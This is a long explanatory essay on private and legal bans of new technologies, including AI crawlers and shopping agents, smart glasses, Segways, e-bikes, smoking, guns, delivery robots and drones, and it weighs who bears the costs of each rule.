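The best evidence on what websites lose by blocking AI crawlers comes from news publishers. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, studied 30 large ones, 24 of which eventually used robots.txt to refuse the crawlers, mostly from mid-2023. Because the publishers blocked at different times, the researchers could compare the change in each one's traffic after blocking with the change over the same period at publishers that had not yet blocked or never did. They ended the main analysis in May 2024, when Google introduced AI summaries above its search results and disrupted everyone's traffic.

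Weekly visits to websites fell by about 7% within six weeks of the sites blocking crawlers. Two commercial estimates of web traffic and a panel that records the browsing of American households all gave similar figures. The fall in the household panel can't be explained simply by the missing crawlers, because the panel records people's browsing.

Zhao and Berman tested several other explanations. Traffic at the blocking sites had not been falling faster before the blocks, and 19 of the 24 sites made no other change to their robots.txt files at the time. When they assigned fake blocking dates at random, the effect disappeared.

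The result is still uncertain. The household panel estimate is compatible with anything from a 14% fall to a 2% rise. The effect can't be distinguished from statistical noise after about 20 weeks, and there is no sign of it among news sites ranked below the top 100.

The cause is unclear too. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocked publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. But many of the publishers' new rules applied to crawlers that gather training data, and blocking those would hardly change an existing chatbot's answers within six weeks. The study is good evidence that blocking didn't bring readers back, but weaker evidence that it drove them away.

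A publisher that leaves its site open can lose readers as well. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026), which models the effect of AI search on publishers, cites an estimate that Google's AI summaries cut traffic to the affected Wikipedia articles by about 15%. Some publishers may therefore accept a short-term loss from blocking so that they can bargain for licence fees later, a possibility Zhao and Berman raise.

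There is much less evidence about shops. In the same study, fewer than 10% of the top retailers had disallowed AI bots, compared with roughly 75% of the 30 news publishers. A chatbot can give people the news without sending them to a newspaper, but it can't supply a shop's goods, so a shop that admits an agent may still make the sale.

eBay's results show no obvious damage. Its revenue rose 15% to $3.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after the new agreement took effect, Brady reports. But nobody knows what its revenue would have been without the ban, and agents may have been placing too few orders for the ban to matter either way.

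### A shop's calculation

To see why a shop might block agents today and admit them next year, suppose a large garden retailer has 1,000 customers a month who would like to use an agent. It earns $10 on each order. When people shop by hand, it earns another $3 per order from sponsored listings and impulse purchases. Agents ignore both, and they also cause extra disputes that cost $1 per order on average. An order is therefore worth $13 when placed by hand and $9 when placed by an agent.

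Suppose a retailer gets 1,000 orders from customers who would rather use agents. If the retailer and all its rivals block agents, most of these customers will put up with shopping by hand, and the retailer keeps 900 orders. If it alone admits agents, it keeps all 1,000 orders and attracts 200 more from its rivals. If its rivals admit agents and it doesn't, 400 customers leave.

| | Rivals block agents | Rivals admit agents |
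|---|---|---|
| Retailer blocks agents | 900 × $13 = $11,700 | 600 × $13 = $7,800 |
| Retailer admits agents | 1,200 × $9 = $10,800 | 1,000 × $9 = $9,000 |

The retailer does better by matching its rivals, whether they block agents or admit them. With these numbers, industry-wide bans could look stable and then collapse quickly after a few large shops changed their minds. All the shops would then earn less than when everyone was blocking.

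The retailer also loses bargaining power once its rivals admit agents. While they are still blocking, it would need a commission of more than 75 cents per order to make admitting agents worthwhile, since 1,200 orders at $9.75 earn the same $11,700 as blocking. An agent's maker might be willing to pay that to offer the shop to its users. Once the rivals admit agents, the retailer gains from doing so even without a commission, so its threat to keep them out is no longer credible. A shop that intends to sell permission should therefore do so before its rivals admit agents.

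Maria's small garden shop sells no advertising, so an order placed by hand might be worth only a little more to it than one placed by an agent. It would therefore have less reason than Amazon to block agents. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, around a tenth of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

### Security, or a way to keep out rivals?

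Critics doubt what large platforms say about agents partly because of advertising, but they also object that a platform can admit its own agent and shut out competing ones. Amazon has a shopping assistant called Rufus as well as Buy for Me, and Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* reports a fear that Amazon's rules for outside agents protect it from competition. Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, compared the situation to a shop that lets customers bring a personal shopper only if that person works for the shop. He told The Verge that such a person is a sales associate, not a personal shopper.

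The comparison identifies a real conflict of interest. An agent that works for Maria should tell her when another shop sells the same gloves for less. Amazon has little reason to build an assistant that does this reliably. If it excludes all other assistants, its customers will have no independent agent to check Amazon's suggestions as they shop.

Amazon replies that outside agents are bad for security and service. It accused Muse of capturing customers' login details and hiding its identity, and Jassy has said that many agents get prices, delivery times and stock wrong. These concerns are reasonable, since a customer who receives the wrong item will probably complain to Amazon, whoever made the agent. The trouble at The RealReal shows that an agent can inconvenience other shoppers too.

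Amazon's conduct doesn't fit its explanation very well, though. Merchants have complained that Buy for Me shows out-of-date information about their products, one of the faults Jassy finds in other companies' agents. By late 2025, Amazon had also added restrictions on shopping agents from OpenAI and Google to its website's code, according to Modern Retail. These restrictions work only on visitors that identify themselves, so identifying itself is evidently not enough for an agent to gain access.

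A platform could answer the objection by publishing its conditions for access and holding its own agent to them. Amazon, for example, might require every agent, including its own Buy for Me, to identify itself, show the current price, keep passwords away from the model and get the customer's approval before paying. It would then admit any outside agent that met these conditions. If it still refused one, its concern about security would be hard to believe.

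Private deals are worse for competition than published conditions, even when the platform has no agent of its own. OpenAI and Google have the resources to negotiate with every large retailer, but a start-up with a better agent doesn't, and its agent is of little use to shoppers if the big shops refuse it. The payment networks' schemes could help, because one registration might satisfy thousands of shops. But Visa and Mastercard would then decide which agents can shop at all, so a refusal from them would hurt a start-up more than a refusal from a single retailer.

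## Who bears the cost of private bans?

Private bans can be unfair to individuals in two ways. Some people lose a tool they need because a gatekeeper has excluded it. A start-up whose agent the big shops refuse can look for other partners, but a customer who depends on a banned device may have no alternative. Other people go unprotected because no gatekeeper has acted for them, for instance when one employer keeps a risky product out of the workplace and another never considers it. Exceptions to bans would help people who have lost a tool, but not workers whose employer has no rule.

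### Glasses that read aloud

A blind person wearing smart glasses can look at a letter and ask what it says. The camera takes a picture, an AI model reads the text, and a speaker in the frame plays it aloud. The glasses can also describe a room, or let a sighted volunteer see through the camera and give directions. For people with hearing loss, some smart glasses show speech as captions on the lens.

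Other disabled people use smart glasses too. In Aestumanda's *Calling smart glasses ‘predator technology’ ignores disabled people who rely on them* (2026), Colin Hughes, a former BBC producer who cannot hold a phone, says he uses them to make calls and take photographs by voice, and has become the family photographer for the first time.

Meta did not build its glasses as an aid for blind people. Kelley, who reviewed them for the American Foundation for the Blind, calls their usefulness to blind people pure chance and credits the mass market for a price that starts below $300. Specialist eyewear can cost around $5,000, according to an access expert at Vision Australia cited by Man of Many. Meta now advertises the glasses as an accessibility tool, as Koever (2026) points out in *Meta hat kein Blinden-Hilfsmittel entwickelt* ("Meta has not developed an aid for the blind").

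It is unclear how many owners of AI glasses are disabled. *Meta is giving away 15,000 AI glasses* (Moon, 2026) reports that Meta gave that many pairs to an Irish sight-loss charity in August 2026, but a gift from a company under heavy criticism shows little about demand. Aled Brassington, an optometrist near Manchester, says most of his buyers have a visual impairment or a learning difficulty, though an optometrist's customers are hardly typical of all buyers. One customer, who can barely read, now has the glasses read his letters and medicine packets to him.

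SmarterArticles' *Pervert Glasses, Real Harm* (2026) looked for but found no evidence that any of the British venues that restricted the glasses in August had consulted a disability organisation. Two months later, the sight-loss charities Royal National Institute of Blind People (RNIB) and Guide Dogs warned that the bans risked excluding disabled customers.

### Segways at Disneyland

American courts have already considered a case in which a business refused a new device that some disabled customers relied on. In 2006 Tina Baughman asked to bring her Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle ridden standing up, to Disneyland for her daughter's eighth birthday. She has muscular dystrophy, which makes it hard for her to get up from a seat. Disney's theme parks allowed wheelchairs and motorised scooters but no two-wheeled vehicles. Disney refused her request, and she sued.

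The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 requires businesses open to the public to make reasonable changes to their policies when those changes are necessary for disabled customers. Disney argued that a change was "necessary" only if the customer could not do without it. Baughman had said in three earlier lawsuits that she relied on a scooter or wheelchair, and the judges did not let her contradict that, so she was certain to lose under Disney's reading.

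The Ninth Circuit rejected that reading in *Baughman v. Walt Disney World Co* (2012). Chief Judge Alex Kozinski pointed out that it would make ramps unnecessary too, since a paralysed person can drag himself up a flight of steps. The act entitles disabled people to "full and equal enjoyment", so a business has to consider how its other customers use the place and take reasonable steps to give disabled customers a similar experience. Sitting down and standing up all day would have hurt Baughman, and on a Segway she would have been at eye level with everyone else.

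The business may still weigh cost, disruption and safety, but it must base its safety rules on actual risks, not speculation, and consider new devices as they appear.

Disney still kept its ban. The Ninth Circuit had not ordered it to admit Segways and had left it free to prove that they were unsafe. Baughman had also sued under state law in a California court, where Disney's chief safety officer explained that a Segway can lurch forward or back if someone bumps the rider. Baughman replied that she had ridden hers for more than 600 hours without an accident, but she brought no expert. Justice Moore (2013), in *Baughman v. Walt Disney World*, ruled that her evidence was not enough.

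A separate class action over Disney's Segway ban ended in a settlement, in which Disney kept the ban but agreed to develop a four-wheeled vehicle for people who need to stand. The US Justice Department and 23 state attorneys general objected to the settlement, and people with severe disabilities testified that they needed their Segways. Judge Dubina (2012) upheld it in *Ault v. Walt Disney World Co* because Disney would probably have won at trial on safety grounds, leaving the disabled visitors with nothing.

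The plaintiffs estimated that 4,000 to 7,000 disabled Americans relied on Segways, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Ault v. Walt Disney World Co*. Disney had to provide at least fifteen of its own vehicles as substitutes and charged a daily fee for them. Two objectors complained that the substitute looked like a scooter and would make their disabilities more obvious.

### Applying the test to a cinema

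Suppose an American cinema refuses all camera glasses, and two customers complain. A blind man uses his to find the right screen and read the snack menu. A deaf woman uses hers for captions. No ruling cited here concerns smart glasses, so the answers below are inferences from the Segway cases.

1. **Does the ADA apply?** Yes. A cinema is open to the public, and its ban is a policy it could change.
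2. **Is an exception necessary?** The cinema can't simply reply that both customers are able to sit through a film without glasses. The deaf woman needs captions to follow the dialogue, but federal rules already require most American cinemas to lend caption devices for films that have captions. If the device works well, she may not need her own glasses. The blind man has a better claim in the foyer, where equipment that describes the film is no use to him. An usher could guide him, but Hughes argues that accessible technology makes such help a choice, and the Ninth Circuit took Baughman's comfort and dignity seriously.
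3. **Is the exception reasonable?** The cinema can point to piracy and other customers' privacy. The rule about "actual risks" concerns safety, so it doesn't strictly cover these worries, though a judge would probably still want evidence. Letting the man wear his glasses in the foyer and put them away during the film would cost the cinema very little.
4. **Would it fundamentally alter the business?** The cinema would have to show this, and would probably fail. The Supreme Court let the golfer Casey Martin ride a cart in tournaments where everyone else had to walk, which was a bigger change to golf than a pair of glasses in the foyer would be to a cinema.

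The cinema would therefore probably lose if it allowed no exceptions, and win if it banned the glasses only during the film and supplied working substitutes.

Mobility aids get stronger protection than glasses. Under a Justice Department regulation, a business must allow a powered mobility device unless it can show that such devices cannot be operated safely there. According to FindLaw's *§ 28.36.311 Mobility devices*, if the customer has no disability card, staff must accept a spoken assurance that the device is for a mobility disability, unless what they see contradicts it. No similar rule requires staff to accept a blind customer's assurance about glasses.

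The opposite approach is to demand proof before anyone can buy the device. On 30 November 2026, Britain's Liberal Democrats proposed restricting sales of camera glasses to people with a certificate of vision impairment or an assessment from a health-service specialist (Faisal, 2026, *UK Urged to Limit Camera Smart Glasses to Blind Buyers Only*). Hughes's muscle condition would not qualify him, and neither a deaf person who wanted captions nor Brassington's customer who can barely read would qualify.

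In Britain, the Equality Act requires businesses to make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers, such as admitting a guide dog, according to RNIB. Even that well-known right is hard to enforce. In the BBC's *Refused service yet again with my guide dog*, a guide dog owner writes that when a shop turns her away, she has to gather the evidence and bring the case herself, which is "mostly not worth doing".

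British cinemas also offer substitutes. The UK Cinema Association has said that hearing audiences resist screenings with on-screen captions, so cinemas schedule few of them. According to Your Local Cinema, the association helped pay for WatchWord, glasses that show captions only to the wearer. But Odeon lends them at 14 cinemas, for selected films and times, according to the University of Southampton's *Captioned Specs (available in some cinemas for some films)*. As with Disney's vehicles, customers can use the substitute only where and when the business provides it, unlike a device of their own.

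### When the banned tool is an AI agent

AI agents could help people who find websites difficult to use. Someone who can't control a mouse could tell an agent what to buy. Someone who uses a screen reader, which speaks the text on a page, could have an agent fill in a form whose buttons have no labels. If a shop blocks agents, a customer who can use its website unaided can still place an order, but for a customer with severe arthritis, the block might amount to exclusion.

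The barriers are well documented. WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University, runs automated checks on a million popular home pages each year, and in 2025 it found accessibility errors on about 95% of them. Much less is known about how many disabled people rely on agents, how often the agents succeed where the person could not, or how many people have lost access because a website blocked one. These harms are inferred from what agents can do and from experience with glasses and Segways.

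The law is also less settled online, because American courts disagree about whether the ADA covers a business with no physical premises. A shop might answer that it takes orders by telephone. Under *Baughman*, the question would then be whether waiting on hold is a similar experience to shopping on the website.

Blocking could also harm disabled people who use no agent at all, if a detector mistakes their dictation or keyboard navigation for software.

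### E-bikes and the people who live by them

People without disabilities can also need a banned device. New York City has more than 60,000 app delivery workers, many of whom ride electric bicycles and charge the batteries at home. Some of these batteries catch fire. The city's fire department counted 268 lithium-ion battery fires in 2023, which killed 18 people.

Many landlords and housing co-operatives responded by banning the bikes. The city's housing authority, a public landlord, proposed its own ban in 2022 and backed away after delivery workers and others objected. A courier in a building with a ban has to pay for storage, carry a heavy battery elsewhere to charge, or break the rule and risk losing the apartment. There is little data on how many couriers have done each, or how much income they have lost.

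The neighbours have at least as strong a claim, because a battery fire in a hallway can trap people who never chose the risk. As with hoverboards, a safety standard offers an alternative to a full ban. Since September 2023 New York has prohibited the sale of uncertified e-bikes, so a landlord could admit certified bikes and refuse the rest. But certified bikes cost more, so the poorest couriers would bear most of the cost of this rule too. In 2024 the city began testing outdoor charging stations, which spread the cost among taxpayers, though the first trial involved only about a hundred workers.

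### People who can't easily object

Bans also protect people who can't easily protect themselves. SmarterArticles recounts a case from a BBC investigation in which a man used smart glasses to secretly film a 21-year-old woman on her lunch break. The video, which showed her phone number, drew 1.3 million views, and strangers began calling her. Swedish newspapers found that contract workers in Kenya were reviewing footage from Meta's glasses, including scenes in bedrooms and bathrooms. A bystander can't refuse any of this if she doesn't know the camera is on.

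Staff can't walk away as easily as customers can. A cashier who suspects a shopper is filming her can't leave the till, and if she complains, she risks an argument with someone her employer wants to please. Retail Gazette's *Should retailers ban smart glasses from their stores?* (2026) argues that a clear policy gives her something to enforce, but it calls a total ban a sledgehammer. A patient in a hospital bed is in an even weaker position. Hughes himself accepts restrictions in changing rooms, medical settings and courtrooms.

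Whether a pub bans glasses or only filming partly decides who bears the risk of mistakes. A ban on glasses takes away a blind customer's aid even if he films nobody. A rule against filming, like Wetherspoon's, would barely affect disabled customers, but staff can miss a recording, as UC Today notes, so they would have to put up with any filming that goes unnoticed.

A reasonable compromise would depend on the place. In a changing room, secret filming does so much harm that a full ban makes sense, with staff on hand to help disabled customers. In a supermarket aisle, the harm is usually smaller and the aid more useful, so disabled customers should be able to keep their glasses on. They shouldn't have to wear a badge to do so, since some, like the objectors in the Disney case, will not want to advertise a disability.

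### Smoke at work

The cashier is protected only if her employer decides to act. American workers were in the same position with tobacco smoke until states and cities passed smoke-free laws. Researchers measured the results unusually well.

Many employers restricted smoking without waiting for a law. About 79% of workplaces restricted smoking indoors from 2001 to 2010, according to *Workplace smoking restrictions and support for smoking cessation in the USA*, but coverage varied with employees' occupation, income and education. In the federal government's Current Population Survey for 1999, more than three-quarters of white-collar workers reported a smoke-free workplace, compared with only 43% of people who prepared or served food.

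The difference showed up in workers' blood levels of cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. Nonsmokers with more cotinine have breathed more smoke. *Temporal Trends of Secondhand Smoke Exposure* studied nonsmoking workers between 2001 and 2010, leaving out those exposed at home. Average levels in food service jobs ranged from 0.041 to 0.088 nanograms per millilitre, compared with 0.028 to 0.034 in education and science.

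A low national average could hide heavily exposed groups. Missouri had no comprehensive statewide law in 2007 and 2008, and 11.5% of its workers were exposed to smoke at work. But *Demographic and Geographic Differences in Exposure to Secondhand Smoke in Missouri Workplaces* used a statistical model to predict a rate of 40% for young, white, nonsmoking men with low incomes and little education in small rural areas.

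Smoking laws covered workplaces where employers had not banned smoking themselves. Researchers interviewed 53 San Francisco bartenders before and after California's ban took effect in bars in January 1998. Of the 39 who had reported symptoms such as coughing and wheezing, 23 no longer had them a month or two later. The study was small and had no comparison group, but the bartenders also did better on breathing tests after the ban.

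National figures fit this account without proving it. Cotinine in nonsmoking workers fell by about 78% between the surveys of 1988–94 and 2001–02, and by another 25% by 2010. More states were passing smoke-free laws and fewer people were smoking, and the researchers could not separate the causes.

Smoking rules did not always protect workers, either. *Workplace Secondhand Smoke Exposure in the U.S. Trucking Industry* found no link between workers' nicotine exposure and their terminal's official policy or a state or county ban. But nonsmokers who believed their workplace had no policy were exposed to more nicotine. This suggests that a rule does little good if nobody at the terminal knows about it or enforces it.

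### Will protection from AI be as uneven?

A similar pattern is likely with AI. New York's school district is big enough to set terms for its vendors, but a small rural district with one technician will often have to accept the software's default settings. In a survey by RAND, a research organisation, 67% of low-poverty districts had trained teachers to use AI by autumn 2024, compared with 39% of high-poverty districts. These figures cover training, not restrictions, so they show only that richer districts were doing more about AI.

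Workplaces probably differ in the same way. A software company can block unapproved agents on its laptops, but a hairdresser who keeps clients' details on her own phone has nobody to do this for her. If an agent leaks those details, her clients bear part of the loss. There is little evidence of how AI restrictions vary by occupation compared with the tobacco surveys, so this is an inference from the tobacco precedent.

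Researchers could treat a smoking ban as protection because breathing less smoke is good for everyone, but an AI ban may remove help along with harm. If a survey found that lawyers worked under more AI restrictions than waiters, researchers would still have to measure results such as data leaks, mistakes and time saved to tell which group was better off.

The same problem arises with pupils who have AI at home. In a Pew Research Center survey of American teenagers in autumn 2025, 62% of those in households earning at least $75,000 a year used ChatGPT, against 52% in poorer households. The gap is moderate, and the figures don't show who had a paid subscription or a parent who could help. Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, was used by 14% of the poorer teenagers and 7% of the richer ones. Poorer teenagers may therefore be getting less help with schoolwork from AI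 at home and making more use of the companion chatbots that worry schools.

A school ban doesn't change these differences at home, but it removes the one place where every pupil could use the same tool with a teacher supervising. If AI tutoring works, the ban will widen the gap between rich and poor pupils. If pupils mostly use AI to avoid thinking, those with less access to it at home could end up learning more. The test score gains and early suspensions that followed phone bans were spread unevenly among pupils, so neither result should be assumed. Pew surveyed teenagers aged 13 to 17, most of them older than the children covered by New York's moratorium, so its figures are weak evidence of how unequal access is among the pupils who have lost AI at school.

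## When does the law adopt, support or overrule a private ban?

A legislature could turn private bans on smart glasses into law to protect people from secret filming, as smoke-free laws protected bartenders whose employers had not banned smoking. It could also leave the choice to owners and decide only what happens when an owner has said nothing. Or it could overrule the bans or replace them with permits. Lawmakers have tried most of these approaches on older technologies, especially guns and drones.

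### Courts and governments ban smart glasses

New York became the first US state to bar smart glasses from its courts on 20 July 2026, according to *New York State Court System Bans Wearing Smart Glasses in Court Buildings* (Andrus, 2026). The ban covers all 1,240 state, county, town and village courts (The East Hampton Star, 2026). It applies to any eyewear or headwear that can record video or audio, with or without prescription lenses. Visitors must hand the glasses to court staff before entering, so anyone who relies on them to see needs to bring an ordinary pair.

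The New York ban resembles the bans in pubs and theatres, but it grew out of existing restrictions on recording in court. In *Prohibition Against Smart Glasses in Court Facilities* (Barry, 2026), the court system's executive director explains that it is meant to stop people from secretly recording proceedings, which state law and court rules already forbid. New York has kept video cameras out of its courtrooms, with few exceptions, for nearly 75 years. The ban came before most of the British venues announced theirs. Court administrators made it for their own buildings, so it is closer to a house rule than to a statute.

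The New York administrators are more likely to have looked to other courts. Philadelphia's courts had already posted a notice, the First Judicial District of Pennsylvania's *No Smart Glasses*, saying that they refuse entry to anyone who has recording glasses without the court's written permission. Courts in England and Wales prohibit Meta's glasses because of existing limits on taking pictures in court, according to Reuters' *Factbox-Countries weigh banning smart glasses over privacy concerns* (2026).

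Australia's government is considering a ban in its role as an employer. In September its public service minister, Katy Gallagher, asked for advice on whether to prohibit camera glasses in government workplaces and what exemptions people might need. A ban would protect officials and their documents but would not apply to private businesses such as cafés.

Norway's government has gone further and wants a national law. In July 2026, Finn Myrstad of the Norwegian Consumer Council called for a study of a ban. He said opticians should take responsibility in the meantime because a ban could take a long time, Teknisk Ukeblad's *Forbrukerrådet* reported. Line Coll, head of the data protection authority, suggested that parliament consider halting sales until it had studied the matter. The digitalisation minister had already ruled out studying a ban, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Datatilsynet*.

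In August, Norway's education minister asked municipalities and schools to ban the glasses, and several did. On 25 August the digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, announced an expert panel and urged companies to write their own workplace rules, according to MLex's *Norwegian minister calls on employers, expert panel to tighten rules* (2026). CTV News' *Norway to crack down on use of smart glasses* reported that she was considering a ban on features that recognise strangers' faces in public but did not want to ban the glasses themselves. Tung left the government soon afterwards, and her successor, Torgeir Micaelsen, came to the opposite conclusion about banning the glasses, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Digitaliseringsministeren vurderer forbud mot KI-briller*.

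On 5 October Norway's government announced that it would propose a temporary ban on smart glasses in some places. These could include schools, playgrounds, clinics and gyms with changing rooms, and perhaps parks, beaches, museums and shopping centres, according to ABC News' *Privacy concerns put smart glasses under scrutiny as Norway seeks temporary ban* (2026). People could still use the glasses privately and in some other places, and the government was considering exceptions for vulnerable groups. An expert group would meanwhile advise on permanent rules.

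The ban is not yet law. Digi.no's *Universiteter jobber med forbud mot KI-briller* (2026) reported that on 23 November the government was still preparing the bill and several universities had begun drafting their own rules. Resvoll (2026) reported in *Meta om norsk KI-brille-forbud* that Meta's product chief hoped the final version would take account of people who get a lot of value from the glasses.

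A law of this kind would have the most effect in parks and on beaches, where nobody controls who enters. In a gym that already bans the glasses, it would mainly give staff stronger grounds for turning away a customer who argues. But it might also stop a museum from letting visitors use the glasses as an audio guide.

Other lawmakers have been more reluctant. Around the time of Norway's announcement, California's governor vetoed a bill to penalise people who use smart glasses to record others without permission in places such as changing rooms and doctors' offices. The European Commission has not proposed a law on the glasses, although one member of the European Parliament has urged it to consider acting.

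### Who has to put up the sign?

Most shop owners have never decided whether a customer may bring in a robot, so the law needs a default rule that applies when the owner has said nothing. American states have fought for years over what that rule should be for guns.

At common law, an owner who opens a shop to the public permits anyone to enter, including people lawfully carrying guns, until she says otherwise. In 2023 Hawaii reversed this presumption for guns by making it a crime to carry one onto someone else's property without the owner's express permission, given by a clear sign or by unambiguous written or spoken consent. California, Maryland, New Jersey and New York adopted similar rules.

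All five states were responding to a 2022 Supreme Court decision that the US Constitution protects a right to carry handguns outside the home for self-defence. On 25 June 2026, in *Wolford v. Lopez*, the Court struck down Hawaii's rule by six votes to three as it applied to licensed gun carriers on private property open to the public. The other four states' rules for shops are now unlikely to survive.

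Hawaii argued that its law only protected property. An owner could admit or refuse guns under either default, and nobody has a right to carry a gun into a shop against the owner's wishes. Justice Samuel Alito accepted this but replied that the default often determines whether a customer may bring a gun, because some owners don't care or pay no attention. Some owners who don't mind guns would hesitate to post a sign welcoming them, for fear of putting off other customers.

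Alito described a woman with a carry permit who stops for petrol, lunch, medicine, dry cleaning and groceries. She would need permission at each place, and the employee collecting trolleys in the supermarket car park probably couldn't give it. By the end of the day she could have broken the law at least six times.

Hawaii needed to show that its rule fitted a historical tradition of gun regulation. It relied mainly on eighteenth-century laws that required hunters to get a landowner's consent. The majority thought poaching on farmland was too different from carrying a concealed handgun into a coffee shop. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, thought the old and new laws worked in the same way, because both barred guns unless the landowner allowed them. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued in a separate dissent that the Constitution does not dictate what form an owner's consent must take.

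Stanford law professor John Donohue says in *Stanford's John Donohue on the Supreme Court's Affirmation of Gun Rights* (Stanford Law School, 2026) that a bakery can still turn away customers with guns, but its owner has to act first.

Many Americans would prefer the opposite presumption. Ayres and Jonnalagadda (2021), in *Giving Property Owners Better Control Over Gun Rights*, describe their nationally representative survey of 2,000 adults. About 72% thought a repairman should need permission to bring a gun into a home, and 55.8% preferred a no-gun default in shops. Only about a quarter thought employees should be able to take guns to work without their employer's permission. The answers varied little by region.

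The majority for shops is much smaller than the majorities for homes and hunting land, and *Wolford* concerned only property open to the public. The wording of a question also affects the answers. When Ayres and Jonnalagadda asked about hunting on other people's land, support for letting hunters in by default depended partly on how an owner could change the default. Public opinion could not have saved Hawaii's law anyway. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that a majority's opposition to a constitutional right is not a valid reason to restrict it.

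Nobody has a constitutional right to bring a robot into a shop, so a state has more freedom to choose a default for robots. Suppose that in a town with 100 shops, 15 owners object to robots, 10 welcome them, and 75 have never thought about it.

| What the owner thinks | Number of shops | Robots presumed allowed | Robots presumed forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to robots | 15 | Closed, once the owner puts up a sign | Closed |
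| Has no view | 75 | Open | Closed |
| Welcomes robots | 10 | Open | Open, once the owner puts up a sign |
| **Shops open to robots** | **100** | **85** | **10** |

The owners' opinions are the same in both columns, but a robot can enter more than eight times as many shops under one rule as under the other. Most owners have no particular preference, so neither figure measures what they want.

The totals also depend on every owner knowing the law. Ayres and Jonnalagadda reported substantial ignorance about gun defaults in their journal article on the survey, *Guests with Guns* (2021). An owner who wrongly believes that the law already keeps guns out has no reason to put up a sign. If five of the 15 shopkeepers who object to robots made the same mistake, robots could enter 90 shops.

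A sensible default would put the burden of asking permission or posting a sign on whoever can bear it more easily. Humanoid robots are still rare, and someone who wants to take one into a restaurant can call first, so it would be wasteful for every restaurant to put up a sign in case one arrived. Smart glasses are a harder case because Meta sold millions of pairs last year. A wearer who had to ask at every door would be much like the woman running errands in Alito's example, whereas each shop would need only one sign.

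Camera glasses also raise a constitutional problem that robots mostly don't. Barrett considered a hypothetical state law that made it a crime to wear a hijab into a shop without the owner's express permission. She thought such a law would have to meet the Constitution's protections for religion and speech, even though shop owners may set their own rules. If judges treated recording as protected speech, a state law that banned camera glasses in every shop unless the owner allowed them could face a similar challenge. The Court did not consider this question in *Wolford*.

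The legal default matters even more for websites. When Mehri and colleagues checked the robots.txt files of 569 start-ups, only five disallowed a program that fetches pages at a user's request. Agents could use the other 564 sites if the law presumed they were welcome, but under the opposite presumption they would have to stay away from every site whose owner had not invited them, including many whose owners would be glad to have them.

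Asking permission could be much easier for software than for a customer with a handgun. An agent can read a file in a fraction of a second, so barring agents unless the owner permits them need not be a heavy burden if most sites publish their answer in a standard form. But an owner who has never heard of AI agents won't publish anything, and she would lose the agents' business without knowing why.

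### When the state overrules the owner

A default lets the owner make the final decision, but some laws take that decision away. In 2002 Weyerhaeuser, a timber company, searched vehicles at its paper mill in Valliant, Oklahoma, and fired workers who had left guns in them. Oklahoma's legislature responded in 2004 with a law that stopped employers from banning guns locked in parked cars. Employers sued, and a federal judge blocked the law because he thought it conflicted with federal rules on workplace safety. In *Ramsey Winch v. Henry* (2009) an appeals court disagreed and also rejected the employers' claim that the state had unconstitutionally taken their property.

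More than twenty states now have some version of this law. It overrides an employer's ban on guns in parked cars, but the employer can usually still ban them inside the building. This compromise fits public opinion fairly well. *Guests with Guns* found majority support for a default right to keep a gun in an employer's car park, but most respondents opposed such a right inside the workplace.

A legislature could draw a similar line for smart glasses. It might let a club ban wearing them but not carrying them switched off in a case, or require the club to store them at the door, as New York's courts do. That would help someone who needs the glasses to find her way home, but it would remove the simple rule that lets a doorman at Basement enforce the ban with a bag search.

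State laws on delivery robots mostly overrule cities rather than private owners. Pennsylvania classified the robots as "pedestrians" and allowed those weighing up to 550 pounds to travel on pavements at up to 12 miles an hour, according to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*. Virginia, Idaho, Florida and Wisconsin passed similarly permissive laws. An executive at Starship, which makes the robots, said that ten states and the District of Columbia expressly allowed them at the time, and that the company did business only in those places.

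Cities such as Pittsburgh objected because they feared accidents. An association of city transport officials wanted governments to severely restrict or ban the robots. In pre-emption, as here, a higher level of government displaces the rules of a lower one. The state may already have set the rules for a problem that a city has to handle, such as a blocked wheelchair ramp.

These laws give robots access to the pavement but not to the buildings beside it, so the management of a block of flats can still make a robot wait outside. The University of Pittsburgh also kept some control over a pilot it had agreed to host. It paused the tests after a student who used a wheelchair reported that a robot had partly blocked a kerb ramp, and let them resume once Starship had changed its software.

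Landowners have the least control over what flies overhead. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), a chicken farmer complained about military aircraft that passed 83 feet above his land and frightened his birds to death. The Supreme Court rejected the old idea that ownership extends upwards indefinitely. It held that a landowner owns at least as much of the air above his land as he can occupy or use, and that such low and frequent flights had taken part of the farmer's property. The Court did not set the height at which his rights ended.

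Drones fly in this uncertain zone. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates their flight, and Moe and Andrews say its authority pre-empts most direct local control. In 2016 the city of Newton, Massachusetts, tried to require a landowner's permission for any drone flying below 400 feet over private property. Federal rules generally kept small drones below that height, so the requirement effectively banned them wherever owners did not consent. A federal judge struck it down in 2017.

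Cities can still regulate what drone operators do on the ground. Princeton, Texas, has used its ordinances to set operating hours for drone delivery hubs, Moe and Andrews report. A homeowner can refuse to let a drone take off from or land in her garden, and she may be able to sue if one hovers outside her bedroom window. But she can't stop drones from flying over her property by putting up a sign, and shooting one down could lead to a federal prosecution, because a drone is legally an aircraft.

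### Permits for robots

San Mateo County, just south of San Francisco, is moving towards permits for commercial humanoid robots. A permit system lets operators use robots under certain conditions rather than banning them.

Los Angeles already has rules for delivery robots, which suggest what a permit for humanoids might contain. According to Moe and Andrews, the rules include speed limits, weight caps, signage that meets disability law, and a duty to share data with the city. A humanoid that works among people would probably need other conditions, such as an emergency stop that a bystander can reach.

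Where San Mateo County's permits apply will matter as much as their conditions. California counties generally make such rules only for land outside city limits, and most of the county's residents live in cities. Unless the cities also required permits, a robot could need a permit on one street but not on the next. The cost of a permit would also be easier for a large manufacturer to bear than for someone like Aaron Mehdizadeh, the Dallas entrepreneur who rents out robots such as Stewie.

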